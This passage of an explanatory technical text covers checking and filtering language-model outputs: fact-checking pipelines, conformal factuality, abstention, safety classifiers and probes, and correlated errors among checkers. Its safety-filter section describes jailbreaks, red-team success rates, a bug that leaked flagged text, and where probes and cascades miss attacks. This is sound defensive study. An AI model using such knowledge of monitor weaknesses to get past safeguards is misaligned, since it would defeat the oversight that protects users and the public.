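The pipeline reduced the number of wrong claims from 284 to the 49 described above, a factor of just under six. Masimov and colleagues conclude that it reduced hallucinated content by "roughly an order of magnitude", but they compare the 284 wrong claims with the 32 final answers that contain an error (1.7% of the 1,920). Those 32 answers contain all 49 of the remaining wrong claims.

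Both figures also leave out the errors that the checker accepted. To estimate these, the internist reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing any model's verdict and found five wrong. The sample deliberately overrepresented claims that GPT-5.4 had disputed. After adjusting for this, the study estimates that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%). That is about 452 errors among the 14,274 accepted claims, with a confidence interval of 95 to 963.

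Adding these errors to both sides of the comparison changes the result considerably.

| | Low estimate | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims that the checker accepted | 95 | 452 | 963 |
| All wrong claims before correction | 379 | 736 | 1,247 |
| All wrong claims after correction | 144 | 501 | 1,012 |
| Reduction | 62% | 32% | 19% |

On the central estimate, the pipeline removed about a third of the wrong claims. The checker had flagged only 39% of them, so even perfect correction could not have removed more than that. The calculation assumes that rewriting left the accepted claims unchanged. It also assumes that every corrected claim the checker then accepted was right, which favours the pipeline. The internist judged whether claims were clinically correct, which is a slightly different standard from agreement with the guideline.

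The 1.7% figure for answers needs a similar adjustment. Answers had 7.4 accepted claims on average. If 3.2% of accepted claims are wrong and the errors are independent, about 21% of final answers contain at least one error (about 5% to 40% for the interval above). The true share is probably somewhat lower, because errors tend to cluster in difficult questions.

All five errors the internist found were small changes to real recommendations. For example, two answers put the limit for a fast heart rhythm at 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170. Masimov and colleagues think a simple check of numbers and recommendation wording against the retrieved passages would have caught four of the five. The estimate rests on one reviewer and very few errors, but it is far better evidence about the final answers than the checker's own verdicts.

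### Removing claims until the error rate is low enough

The Leiden and cardiology systems both acted on a claim when a checker gave it a certain verdict or score, without a guarantee on how many errors would remain. With conformal factuality, the operator instead chooses an acceptable error rate first, and a calibration procedure finds how many doubtful claims the system has to remove to meet it.

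Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, introduced the method. It needs a confidence score for every claim, for which a pipeline could use the agreement between repeated answers, and works as follows:

1. Collect *n* answers to questions like those the system will receive, split them into claims, and have people label each claim true or false.
2. For each answer, find the lowest cut-off at which every claim scoring above it is true. This is the score of the answer's most confident false claim.
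3. Arrange the *n* cut-offs from lowest to highest. If *α* is the acceptable share of answers with an error, choose the cut-off in position *k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. In every new answer, keep only the claims that score above this cut-off.

Suppose nine labelled answers have cut-offs of 0.08, 0.15, 0.22, 0.34, 0.41, 0.50, 0.58, 0.71 and 0.96, and the operator accepts errors in 20% of answers. Then *k* is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth cut-off is 0.71. The table uses invented scores to compare how this cut-off and the one for a 10% error rate affect the Curie answer.

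| Claim | Score | Kept at 20% (above 0.71) | Kept at 10% (above 0.96) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pierre Curie was Marie Curie's husband | 0.98 | Yes | Yes |
| She shared the 1903 physics prize with him | 0.95 | Yes | No |
| She won the physics prize again in 1911 | 0.66 | No | No |
| She wrote her 1911 lecture on the train to Stockholm | 0.15 | No | No |

With a 10% limit, the answer to "Who was Marie Curie?" keeps only the statement about whom she married. With a 5% limit, *k* would be 10, but there are only nine cut-offs, so the system would have to remove everything. A 5% limit needs at least 19 labelled answers.

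The guarantee depends on where the new answer's lowest safe cut-off, which is unknown, ranks among the nine known ones. If the new question comes from the same source as the other nine, that cut-off is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined order. It therefore has an 8 in 10 chance of being no higher than the eighth-lowest known value, and in that case every claim the system keeps is true.

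With GPT-4, Mohri and Hashimoto could raise the share of fully correct outputs from 30% to 80% on biographies, from 78% to 93% on search questions and from 75% to 95% on mathematics, while keeping most of the claims.

### What the guarantee assumes

The chosen error rate is an average over questions, so it isn't guaranteed for each answer or subject. If two-thirds of the questions are about famous people and the rest are about obscure ones, a system could meet an 80% guarantee by being fully correct on 95% of the questions about famous people and only 50% of those about obscure people. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), Cherian and colleagues extended the method in 2024 to give guarantees for separate groups of questions.

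The new questions must also resemble the labelled ones. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, found that the guarantee failed when the kind of question changed or when they added distracting material. *CARE* (2026), which applies a related method to omissions in medical summaries, reports better results. When cut-offs were moved between datasets, the results stayed within the 15% limit in 19 of 20 cases and reached 15.5% in the other. The paper attributes this to very cautious cut-offs and still advises recalibrating for each new setting, since the formal guarantee no longer applies.

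If a model labels the calibration answers, the guarantee applies to the share of answers that this model would fault. The actual error rate could be quite different if the labeller is like the cardiology checker, which accepted many wrong claims and rejected many right ones.

Reasoning adds another complication because its claims depend on one another. If the system removes the step "sixteen weeks is 112 days" from the parental-leave answer and keeps "22 June", the date may be right, but the reader can no longer see where it came from. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) maps which claims depend on which and keeps only sets of claims that still make sense together. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) objects that a correct map of the dependencies may not be available in practice.

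A system can also meet its error limit by returning many empty answers, which the method counts as correct because they contain no false claims. If a system with a 20% limit returns nothing for 60% of questions, up to half of its remaining answers can contain an error. Chen and colleagues found that strict limits produced many empty or uninformative answers, and they propose reporting both the share of answers that are not empty and the error rate among those. They also found that small models trained to judge whether a text supports a claim scored claims at least as well as large language models, with less than a hundredth of the computation. More accurate scores let the system remove fewer true claims for the same limit, but the method still cannot supply a fact missing from the original answer.

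### Refusing, answering in part and asking a person

Refusing to answer, which researchers call abstention, also lowers the number of errors at the cost of information. Huang separates the two effects with a formula:

wrong answers per question asked = coverage × error rate among answered questions

Coverage is the share of questions a system answers. Suppose one system answers 900 of 1,000 questions and gets 72 wrong, and a second, more cautious system answers 500 and gets 50 wrong. The second system gives fewer wrong answers per question asked (5.0% against 7.2%), but a user who receives an answer from it has more reason to doubt it (10% against 8%). An operator who sees only one of these error rates could choose the wrong system.

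A system can also be wrong to refuse. Researchers test for this with matched pairs of questions, where the supplied document contains the answer to only one. A good system answers that one and declines the other.

The system can often give a partial answer instead of withholding the whole answer. If a document gives the place of an event but not its date, Huang recommends giving the place and leaving out the date. If the question rests on a false premise, the useful response is to decline and explain why.

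A person can settle cases that the models cannot, but only a limited number of them. The cardiology study suggests starting with the claims on which checkers disagree. GPT-5.4 disputed 11 of 300 claims that the original checker had accepted, and the internist found three of the 11 wrong, compared with two of the 89 other claims in the sample. At that rate, GPT-5.4 would dispute about 520 of all the accepted claims, and a person who read them would find about 140 of the estimated 452 errors. The same number of claims chosen at random would contain about 16. Because the estimate of 140 is based on only 11 disputed claims, the true number could easily be 50 or 300, though even 50 is three times what random reading would find.

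The reviewer could also check the flagged claims before the system rewrites anything. In the cardiology study, this would have meant checking roughly one flag for every three answers, and the reviewer could have stopped the system from turning correct claims into errors.

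## Filtering unsafe outputs

Some accurate answers should not reach the user. Correct instructions for making a chemical weapon would pass every check described so far, because the steps are sound and the sources support them. An output filter checks text against the developer's safety policy, and the system usually blocks text that breaks the policy instead of repairing it.

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but some prompts, called jailbreaks, get a model to give help it was trained to refuse. Universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly all questions in a dangerous field, are the most worrying kind because a person without expertise would need answers to many questions to complete a complex process. Determined users have sometimes defeated filters too, as one participant did in a public trial described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

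### Four places to put a filter

| Position | What the filter receives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The user's message and the conversation so far | The response does not exist yet |
| Response | The text the model has written so far | Its meaning may depend on the request |
| Whole exchange | The request and the response together | There is more text to process, which costs more |
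| Activations | Numbers the model computes internally as it reads and writes | It needs access to the model's internals and has to be trained for that model |

A filter on the request can block an exchange before the model generates anything, but many requests can be answered either safely or dangerously. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) makes this point about biology and cybersecurity, where a general answer may be harmless and a detailed one may help an attacker. OpenAI therefore trains its models to give a safe, less detailed answer to such requests instead of complying fully or refusing. The same reasoning favours filters that take the response into account.

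Conversely, a filter that receives only the response may misjudge it because it lacks the question. "Yes, double the amount and leave it overnight" is harmless advice about bread dough but might be harmful in reply to another question.

Most chat systems display a response while the model is still writing it. Checking the whole response first would make the user wait, so the filter usually scores the text as it streams and stops the response if the score gets too high, though the user may already have read some unsafe text by then.

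A filter that judges each conversation separately can also miss harm that is only apparent across several. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tested a safeguard that combines safety signals from different conversations. The test cases related to violence and self-harm, and usually no single message in them revealed the user's intent.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first system of this kind, which had one classifier for requests and another for responses. Both were language models trained to apply a written policy, called a constitution, that lists allowed and disallowed kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the policy allows explanations of high-school chemistry and disallows help with purifying restricted chemicals. The allowed categories are essential for limiting false rejections because they give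 the classifiers harmless examples that are similar to the dangerous ones.

The training data is mostly synthetic:

1. A model without safety training writes requests in every category of the policy, then harmful and harmless responses to them.
2. Language models translate and reword these examples and put some of them into the style of known jailbreaks.
3. Another model generates new attacks.
4. The team adds large sets of harmless requests and responses.

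If a new danger appears, the developer can change the policy and generate new data without waiting for real cases.

After every token, the response classifier produces a score that estimates the probability that the complete response will be harmful, given the text so far. The system stops the response as soon as a score exceeds the threshold. A longer harmless response therefore has more chances of a false reject, as does a trace with more steps.

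Anthropic tested the classifiers on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. The prompts succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them, so the classifiers stopped about 95% of the attacks that the model's own training did not stop. They increased computation by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 refusals, which was not statistically significant.

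An earlier prototype had withstood more than 3,000 hours of jailbreak attempts by 183 active participants, who could earn up to $15,000, but it refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Sharma and colleagues traced one apparent universal jailbreak from that test to a bug in the surrounding software, which could send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had correctly flagged the harmful text. Measurements of a classifier's accuracy do not cover this kind of fault.

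### Judging the response in its context

In further tests, Anthropic's researchers found exchanges that were harmful as a whole even though one classifier had accepted the request and the other had accepted the response. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which judges the request first, then repeatedly judges the request and response together as the response grows.

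This needed no new training method, since the existing request classifier also worked well on whole exchanges. But the request classifier was larger than the old response classifier, and the change made the filter about 50% more expensive. The rest of the work went into reducing that cost.

### A linear probe inside the model

To process text, a language model turns each token into long lists of numbers, called activations, which it normally discards after use. They carry information about the content of the text. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

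*z* = *w* · *a* + *b*

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᶻ)

Here *a* is the list of activations at one token, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The total *z* is called a logit.

The probe adds little computation because the guarded model has already computed the activations. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe on every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

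In training the probe, the researchers averaged the logits over 16 tokens because a single token can produce a high score by chance. Training was also difficult because the labels apply to whole exchanges, and much of a harmful exchange may be harmless. If two exchanges open with the same paragraph about laboratory equipment and only one goes on to something dangerous, ordinary training would push the probability for the shared paragraph towards 0.5, even though the paragraph is harmless in both.

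To avoid this, the researchers gave each position *t* in the text its own weight in training:

weight at *t* = exp(*zₜ*) / Σ exp(*zₛ*)

where the sum covers all positions *s* in the exchange. If *z* is −4 at one position in the opening and 3 at a position in the dangerous part, the opening position counts about a thousandth as much, so training hardly penalises its low score. In a harmless exchange, the same rule puts most of the weight on the highest scores and penalises false alarms heavily. This suits a filter that stops a response after a single high score.

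The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red teamers, people hired or rewarded for attacking the system. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against it, nearly as few as against a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

Combining the two worked better than either alone, because their errors overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers did. The final system averages their logits:

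*z* = 0.55 *z*(probe) + 0.45 *z*(classifier)

If the probe's logit is 2 and the classifier's is −3, the combined logit is −0.25, or a probability of 44%. The probe alone would have given 88%.

### What a cascade costs and what it loses

The final system is a cascade, with the probe as its first stage and the separate classifier as its second. If *c*₁ is the cost of the first stage, *c*₂ the cost of the second and *e* the share of exchanges escalated, then

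average cost per exchange = *c*₁ + *e* *c*₂

An earlier cascade by Cunningham and colleagues used a small language model as its first stage. This model needed about a third as much compute as the second stage and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade averages 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The first stage accounts for 77% of that total, so escalating fewer exchanges would have saved little. With the probe, the first stage uses almost no compute and escalates about 5.5% of exchanges, for an average of about 0.055 units. This is about an eighth of 0.43, which agrees with the eightfold saving that the researchers report.

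The cascade design accounts for only part of the savings. The earlier cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but a factor of 3 came from a newer, more efficient second-stage model, which leaves a factor of only about 1.8.

Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because a flag only leads to a closer check. On real traffic, the final system escalated 5.5% of exchanges and flagged 0.05% for refusal, or about one in 110 of those escalated.

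A miss at the first stage is final, because the second stage never receives the exchange. If the first stage flags a share *r*₁ of harmful exchanges, and the second flags a share *r*₂ of those it receives, then

recall of the cascade = *r*₁ × *r*₂

If the first stage flags 90% of harmful exchanges (*r*₁) and the second catches 99% of those (*r*₂), the cascade catches 89% overall. Even a perfect second stage would raise this only to 90%, so the first stage needs a low threshold for flagging. In their earlier cascade, Cunningham and colleagues chose a threshold that flagged the vast majority of attacks from internal tests.

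### Four versions compared

The table shows Anthropic's own measurements. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that obtained answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

| Version | Computing cost (first row = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per thousand queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and response classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
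| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade with a small model first | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe first | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The computation figures are relative to the older filter, not to the guarded model. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the latest version adds about 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4.0. This is plausible, since the older filter added 23.7% and the latest version uses 3.5% as much computation as that filter, which comes to about 0.8%.

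Anthropic also describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system, based on the 0.38% rate from 2025. In the newer measurements, the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so the drop is closer to a third. The latest version refused slightly more than the two before it, though all these rates are low.

The vulnerability rates are based on very few events. At the rate in the first row, 198,000 queries would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. At the exchange classifier's rate, they would turn up one or none about half the time. The results suggest the latest version is more robust than the first, but they are too sparse to rank the last three. The test conditions also changed. Participants attacking the two cascades faced four new questions and a different reward scheme, and the filters guarded different Claude models.

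### Google's probes and very long prompts

Google has also deployed probes in its Gemini models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe how they built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They tested the probes only on requests, not responses.

The simplest probe scores each token from the activations in a middle layer, then averages the scores over the prompt. This fails when a short harmful request is surrounded by a lot of harmless text. Suppose ten harmful tokens score 5 each and all others score −1. In a prompt of 20 tokens the average is 2, but in a prompt of 10,000 tokens it is −0.99. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and this probe missed 99% of attacks in long prompts.

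Using the highest score instead of the average avoids this dilution but produces false alarms. If one in a million harmless tokens scored too high, and these errors were independent, a harmless 900,000-token prompt would be flagged 59% of the time. One probe that relied on the highest scores caught every attack in long prompts but also flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens, then uses the highest of these averages. They trained it only on short prompts. Training a probe on long prompts took 22 times as much computation.

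The table compares this probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received each request along with instructions to classify it.

| Test | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in long prompts missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks reworded by another model missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Short ordinary prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
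| Short harmless security questions flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |

The probe did about as well as the language model on some tests and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run, but it missed twice as many of the reworded attacks. Anthropic argues that attackers will find it much harder to manipulate a model's activations than its output. The 42.5% figure is a reason to be cautious about that claim, although Google's probe reads only one layer and covers a field where harmful and legitimate requests look very similar.

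### Setting the two thresholds

Kramár and colleagues also built a cascade that applies two thresholds to the probe's score. It passes requests below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends those in between to a Gemini model to decide. With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.9, for example, a request scoring 0.5 would go to Gemini.

To set the thresholds, the researchers first assigned a weight to each kind of error: 50 for flagging an ordinary prompt, 5 for missing an attack, and 2 for flagging a harmless security question. One extra percentage point of flagged ordinary prompts therefore counts as much as ten extra points of missed attacks. The weights reflect how rare attacks are in real traffic.

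The procedure then works through a set of labelled requests, sorted by the probe's score. At the start, Gemini decides every case. The procedure then hands cases to the probe from both ends, passing those with the lowest scores and flagging those with the highest. At each stage, it extends whichever end adds less weighted error for each Gemini call saved. The error can fall, because the probe is sometimes right where Gemini is wrong. This produces a series of threshold pairs, each with its own error and number of Gemini calls, from which the operator can choose.

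The best setting on the test data sent about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash and had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. A cheaper setting also beat Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of Flash's cost. Kramár and colleagues warn that the error bars are wide and mostly overlap.

In Anthropic's cascade, the probe can only pass an exchange or escalate it. Google's probe can also flag a request by itself. This saves more calls to the larger model, but a harmless request that scores above the upper threshold gets no second check.

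### Topic filters and open-weight classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues describe a different division of work in OpenAI's two-tier monitors. The first tier is a fast classifier that detects a sensitive topic such as biology, and a second classifier, which uses more compute, runs only on exchanges about that topic. Detecting a topic is presumably easier than detecting a disguised request, so the first tier should miss less. But every harmless biology question also goes to the second tier. If 3% of traffic is about biology, the escalated share *e* cannot fall much below 3% unless the first tier misses some biology exchanges.

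For the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, released in April 2025, OpenAI used a monitor that reasons about prompts related to biological and chemical threats. Nerdschalk, a technology site, reports that the monitor blocked 98.7% of the risky prompts in OpenAI's own tests. That figure applies to single prompts. If each new attempt had an independent 1.3% chance of getting through, the monitor would block all ten of ten attempts 88% of the time, but all fifty of fifty only 52% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, so this calculation only illustrates how quickly the chance of blocking every attempt can fall, even when recall is high. OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests in its GPT-6 Astra documentation without the model's production classifiers, so those scores do not measure its filters.

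Organisations that do not develop their own models can download open-weight classifiers and run them themselves. Kramár and colleagues cite two early examples, Llama Guard (2023) and WildGuard (2024). Both check requests and responses, and WildGuard also recognises refusals, so it can help measure how often a system refuses. The categories a classifier has learned may not match the operator's policy, so it needs testing on examples the operator has labelled.

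A general language model can also act as a filter when given the policy in its prompt, but a larger model is not always better. With the same instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 16.0% of short attacks and the smaller Flash missed 8.6%, although Pro flagged only about half as many harmless security questions as Flash. Flash-Lite, the smallest of the three, missed 55% of attacks in long prompts. Kramár and colleagues tried eight other prompts and saw no significant improvement.

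### One hundred harmful exchanges in a million

Suppose a service handles a million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter has a recall of 95% and flags 0.1% of harmless exchanges. The filter catches 95 harmful exchanges and misses five. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so fewer than one in ten flagged exchanges is harmful. The table shows the same calculation for two other false-reject rates, taken from the refusal figures for Anthropic's first and latest systems.

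| Harmless exchanges flagged | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 95 | about 3,800 | 2.4% |
| 0.1% | 95 | about 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.05% | 95 | about 500 | 16% |

For half its flags to be right, the filter could flag at most about one in 10,500 harmless exchanges. The 95% recall figure is less certain than the false-reject rates. Developers can estimate false rejects by counting refusals in ordinary traffic, where almost everything is harmless. They have to measure recall on collected or synthetic attacks, because nobody knows how many harmful exchanges in real traffic went unnoticed.

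These numbers may be acceptable if a flag only blocks one response, but much less so if it closes an account or triggers a report to the authorities.

### Who gets refused

An average false-reject rate doesn't show which users are wrongly refused. Google's selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary prompts but 6.7% of harmless questions about security. If 10,000 of the million exchanges came from chemists, nurses and security staff doing their jobs, and all 1,000 false flags fell on them, the filter would refuse one in ten of their requests while its overall false-reject rate stayed at 0.1%. An operator needs to measure false rejects separately on legitimate requests in the fields the filter covers.

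A developer can also make the system stricter for some users than for others. OpenAI trained Astra so that it can refuse more readily when a user is flagged as potentially high risk. The same approach makes sense for filters, because a larger share of the exchanges they reject will be harmful in a group where harmful exchanges are more common. If one exchange in 100 is harmful, about 91% of the exchanges rejected by the filter with 95% recall and 0.1% false rejects would be harmful.

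Anthropic suggests investigating users who repeatedly set off the classifiers. An investigator has to read the exchanges before drawing a conclusion from the number of flags, because the classifiers tend to flag the same kinds of harmless question. A toxicologist who asks about poisons every day could easily receive three flags in a week. If false flags were instead independent of each other, only about one in 6,500 harmless users would receive three or more in 100 exchanges.

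## Combining several checks

Each check described so far misses some errors, so developers often run several on the same output. The benefit depends on the rule that combines the verdicts and on how often the checks miss the same errors.

### Requiring agreement or taking a vote

Suppose three checkers each accept 30% of wrong answers and reject 5% of right ones, and their mistakes are independent. The table compares the possible rules for releasing an answer.

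| Rule | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One checker alone | 30% | 5% |
| All three must accept | 2.7% | 14.3% |
| At least two must accept | 21.6% | 0.7% |
| One acceptance is enough | 65.7% | 0.01% |

Requiring all three checkers to accept an answer cuts false accepts to less than a tenth but nearly triples false rejects, because any one of them can reject a good answer. A majority vote reduces both, though it stops far fewer wrong answers than requiring all three to accept. It also works only if the checkers are right more often than not. If each accepted 60% of wrong answers, a majority vote would accept about 65%.

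Escalation cascades use the last rule, since they release whatever either stage accepts. The threshold can also fall in between, as in the arrangement for judging proofs, which requires eight acceptances out of 12.

### The calculation for independent errors

The case for adding more checks rests on a short calculation. If a checker accepts a wrong answer with probability *a*, and each check is independent of the others, the answer passes *k* checks with probability *aᵏ*. Let *p* be the share of answers that are right at the start, and assume for now that right answers always pass. The share of right answers among those that pass every check is then

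reliability = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*aᵏ*)

If half the answers are right and *a* is 0.3, reliability is 77% after one check and 99.8% after five. Each further check removes 70% of the remaining errors, so almost any target seems achievable.

### Why later checks catch less

This calculation assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to pass, but some errors are obvious and others are subtle. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 wrong answers contain obvious errors and the other 500 contain subtle ones. If the checker accepts 10% of the first group and 50% of the second, the average acceptance rate is still 30%.

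| Errors left after | 1 check | 2 checks | 3 checks | 5 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 50 | 5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Subtle errors | 250 | 125 | 62.5 | 15.6 |
| All errors | 300 | 130 | 63 | 15.6 |
| If every error passed 30% of the time | 300 | 90 | 27 | 2.4 |

The first check removes 70% of the errors, but the second removes only 57% of those that remain, because most of them are subtle errors, which the checker is worst at catching.

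Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, published in July, works out the general case. (Han uses "cascade" for any series of checks that must all accept.) The corrected formula replaces *aᵏ* with *m*, the mean of *aᵏ* over all the wrong answers:

reliability = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*m*)

In the example above, *m* is 0.0156 after five checks, whereas 0.3⁵ is 0.0024. The gap grows with the variation in *a*, which Han expresses as the correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong answer:

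correlation = (variance of *a*) / (*ā*(1 − *ā*))

Here *ā* is the average of *a*. The correlation is 0 if every error has the same chance of passing, and 1 if the checker always accepts some errors and always rejects the rest. In the example it is about 0.19.

In Han's main case, half the answers are right, the average false-accept rate is 30% and the correlation is 0.3. The last column, calculated from the same model, shows the chance that an error that passed all the earlier checks will also pass the latest one.

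| Checks | Reliability if independent | Reliability with correlation 0.3 | Surviving errors that pass the latest check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% | 30% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% | 51% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% | 62% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% | 74% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% | 86% |

After five checks, 4.7% of the accepted answers are wrong, about 20 times the share calculated by assuming the checks are independent. Reducing the share to 0.1% would take six independent checks or more than 60 correlated ones.

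The paper is a single-author preprint, and Han tested the model only on synthetic data. The simulated verdicts followed the model's own assumptions, so the good fit shows that the estimation method works, not that real checkers behave this way. Han also cites Tsui's 64.5% as the share of a model's own errors that survive self-checking, but Tsui measured it on planted errors. The central argument does not depend on the simulations or that figure, because the mean of *aᵏ* is larger than *āᵏ* whenever *a* varies and there is more than one check. The size of this difference for real checkers remains unmeasured. The formula also assumes that every check has the same chance of accepting a given error, which suits repeated runs of one model better than a mixture of different checkers.

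### The ceiling set by blind spots

Some errors may pass every time. If the checker always accepts a share *s* of the wrong answers, *m* cannot fall below *s*, and reliability cannot rise above

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*s*)

If half the answers are right and the checker has a blind spot covering 10% of the errors, at most 90.9% of the answers it accepts can be right. A better generator that gets 90% of the answers right raises this ceiling to 98.9% with the same blind spot. Running the same checker more times does not raise the ceiling in either case.

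An operator can estimate the correlation by running the checker only twice on each of the generator's known errors. In Han's simulation, this gave an estimate of 0.27 when the true value was 0.30. The ceiling is much harder to estimate, because an error that the checker accepts 97% of the time will pass all of five checks 86% of the time, which makes it look almost the same as a true blind spot. The same error passes all of 50 checks only 22% of the time, and 50 verdicts per error were enough to distinguish the two in the simulation. The distinction hardly matters for a pipeline that runs only five checks, since nearly all such errors get through anyway.

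### When another check does harm

Real checkers also reject right answers, and they are more likely to reject certain ones, such as correct code written in an unusual style. Han gives an example in which half the answers are right at the start, and the checker accepts right answers 67% of the time on average and wrong ones 30% of the time.

| Checks | Right answers left | Wrong answers left | Reliability |
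|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 30% | 69.0% |
| 5 | 18% | 4.9% | 78.7% |
| 10 | 5.5% | 1.8% | 75.1% |
| 20 | 1.0% | 0.6% | 62.3% |

Reliability peaks at five checks and then falls. By the sixth check, the surviving wrong answers are mostly ones the checker is likely to accept, and 77.7% of them pass. Only 76.5% of the surviving right answers pass, because few right answers in this example are almost certain to be accepted. From then on, each check removes a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. A calculation that assumed the checks were independent would show reliability approaching 100% as more were added.

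Han suggests that false rejects only cause delay if the generator can keep trying until an answer passes. But if the new attempts come from the same mix of right and wrong answers, retrying gives the user an answer more often without raising the share of passing answers that are right.

### Nine judges worth about two votes

Votes suffer from shared errors too, and here there are measurements on real models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors, then used a formula from survey sampling:

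effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* the average correlation. With *φ* at 0.391, nine judges are worth 2.18 independent votes. Five are already worth 1.96, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 1/*φ*, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would be expected to happen less than once. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and the 94% that Kohli calculated for independent judges with the same individual error rates. On three other tasks, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. An operator needs labelled examples to identify the best judge, so one without any might still prefer the panel.

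Even when all nine judges gave the same answer, as they did on 319 items, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02%. A pipeline that sends items to a person only when the judges disagree would have released all of these errors.

Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, which might explain some of the shared "errors". But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes. Asking the judges to reason before answering made them slightly more alike, reducing the panel to the equivalent of 1.94 votes. Changing the weight of each judge's vote helped little. The best stable method closed 11% of the gap to independent voting on one task and less on the others.

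Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, derive a lower limit on the error rate of such a panel. In their model, an underlying difficulty shared by all the models causes part of each one's errors. If every model has accuracy *α* and the underlying correlation is *ρ*, even the best possible way of combining an unlimited number of models has an error rate of

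Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − *α*) / √*ρ*)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. On medical questions, the average correlation was 0.55. (This describes the hidden variables behind the errors, so it is not comparable with Kohli's 0.391.) At that level, an unlimited panel of models that are each right 80% of the time would still be wrong about 13% of the time.

### Stronger models share more errors

The evidence suggests that these correlations grow as models improve. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the multiple-choice answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even after the analysis allowed for models from the same company. Mistakes in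 the answer key might explain some of this, because two good models would then agree on the right answer and both be marked wrong.

The same study used one model's answers as the standard for marking another's. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. Stronger generators also make errors that are harder to detect, whereas weak generators leave surface flaws such as self-contradictions, according to *Variation in Verification* (2025).

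*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) found a similar pattern in a specialised field. It tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly, while a majority vote of all 15 got 84.3%. When models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

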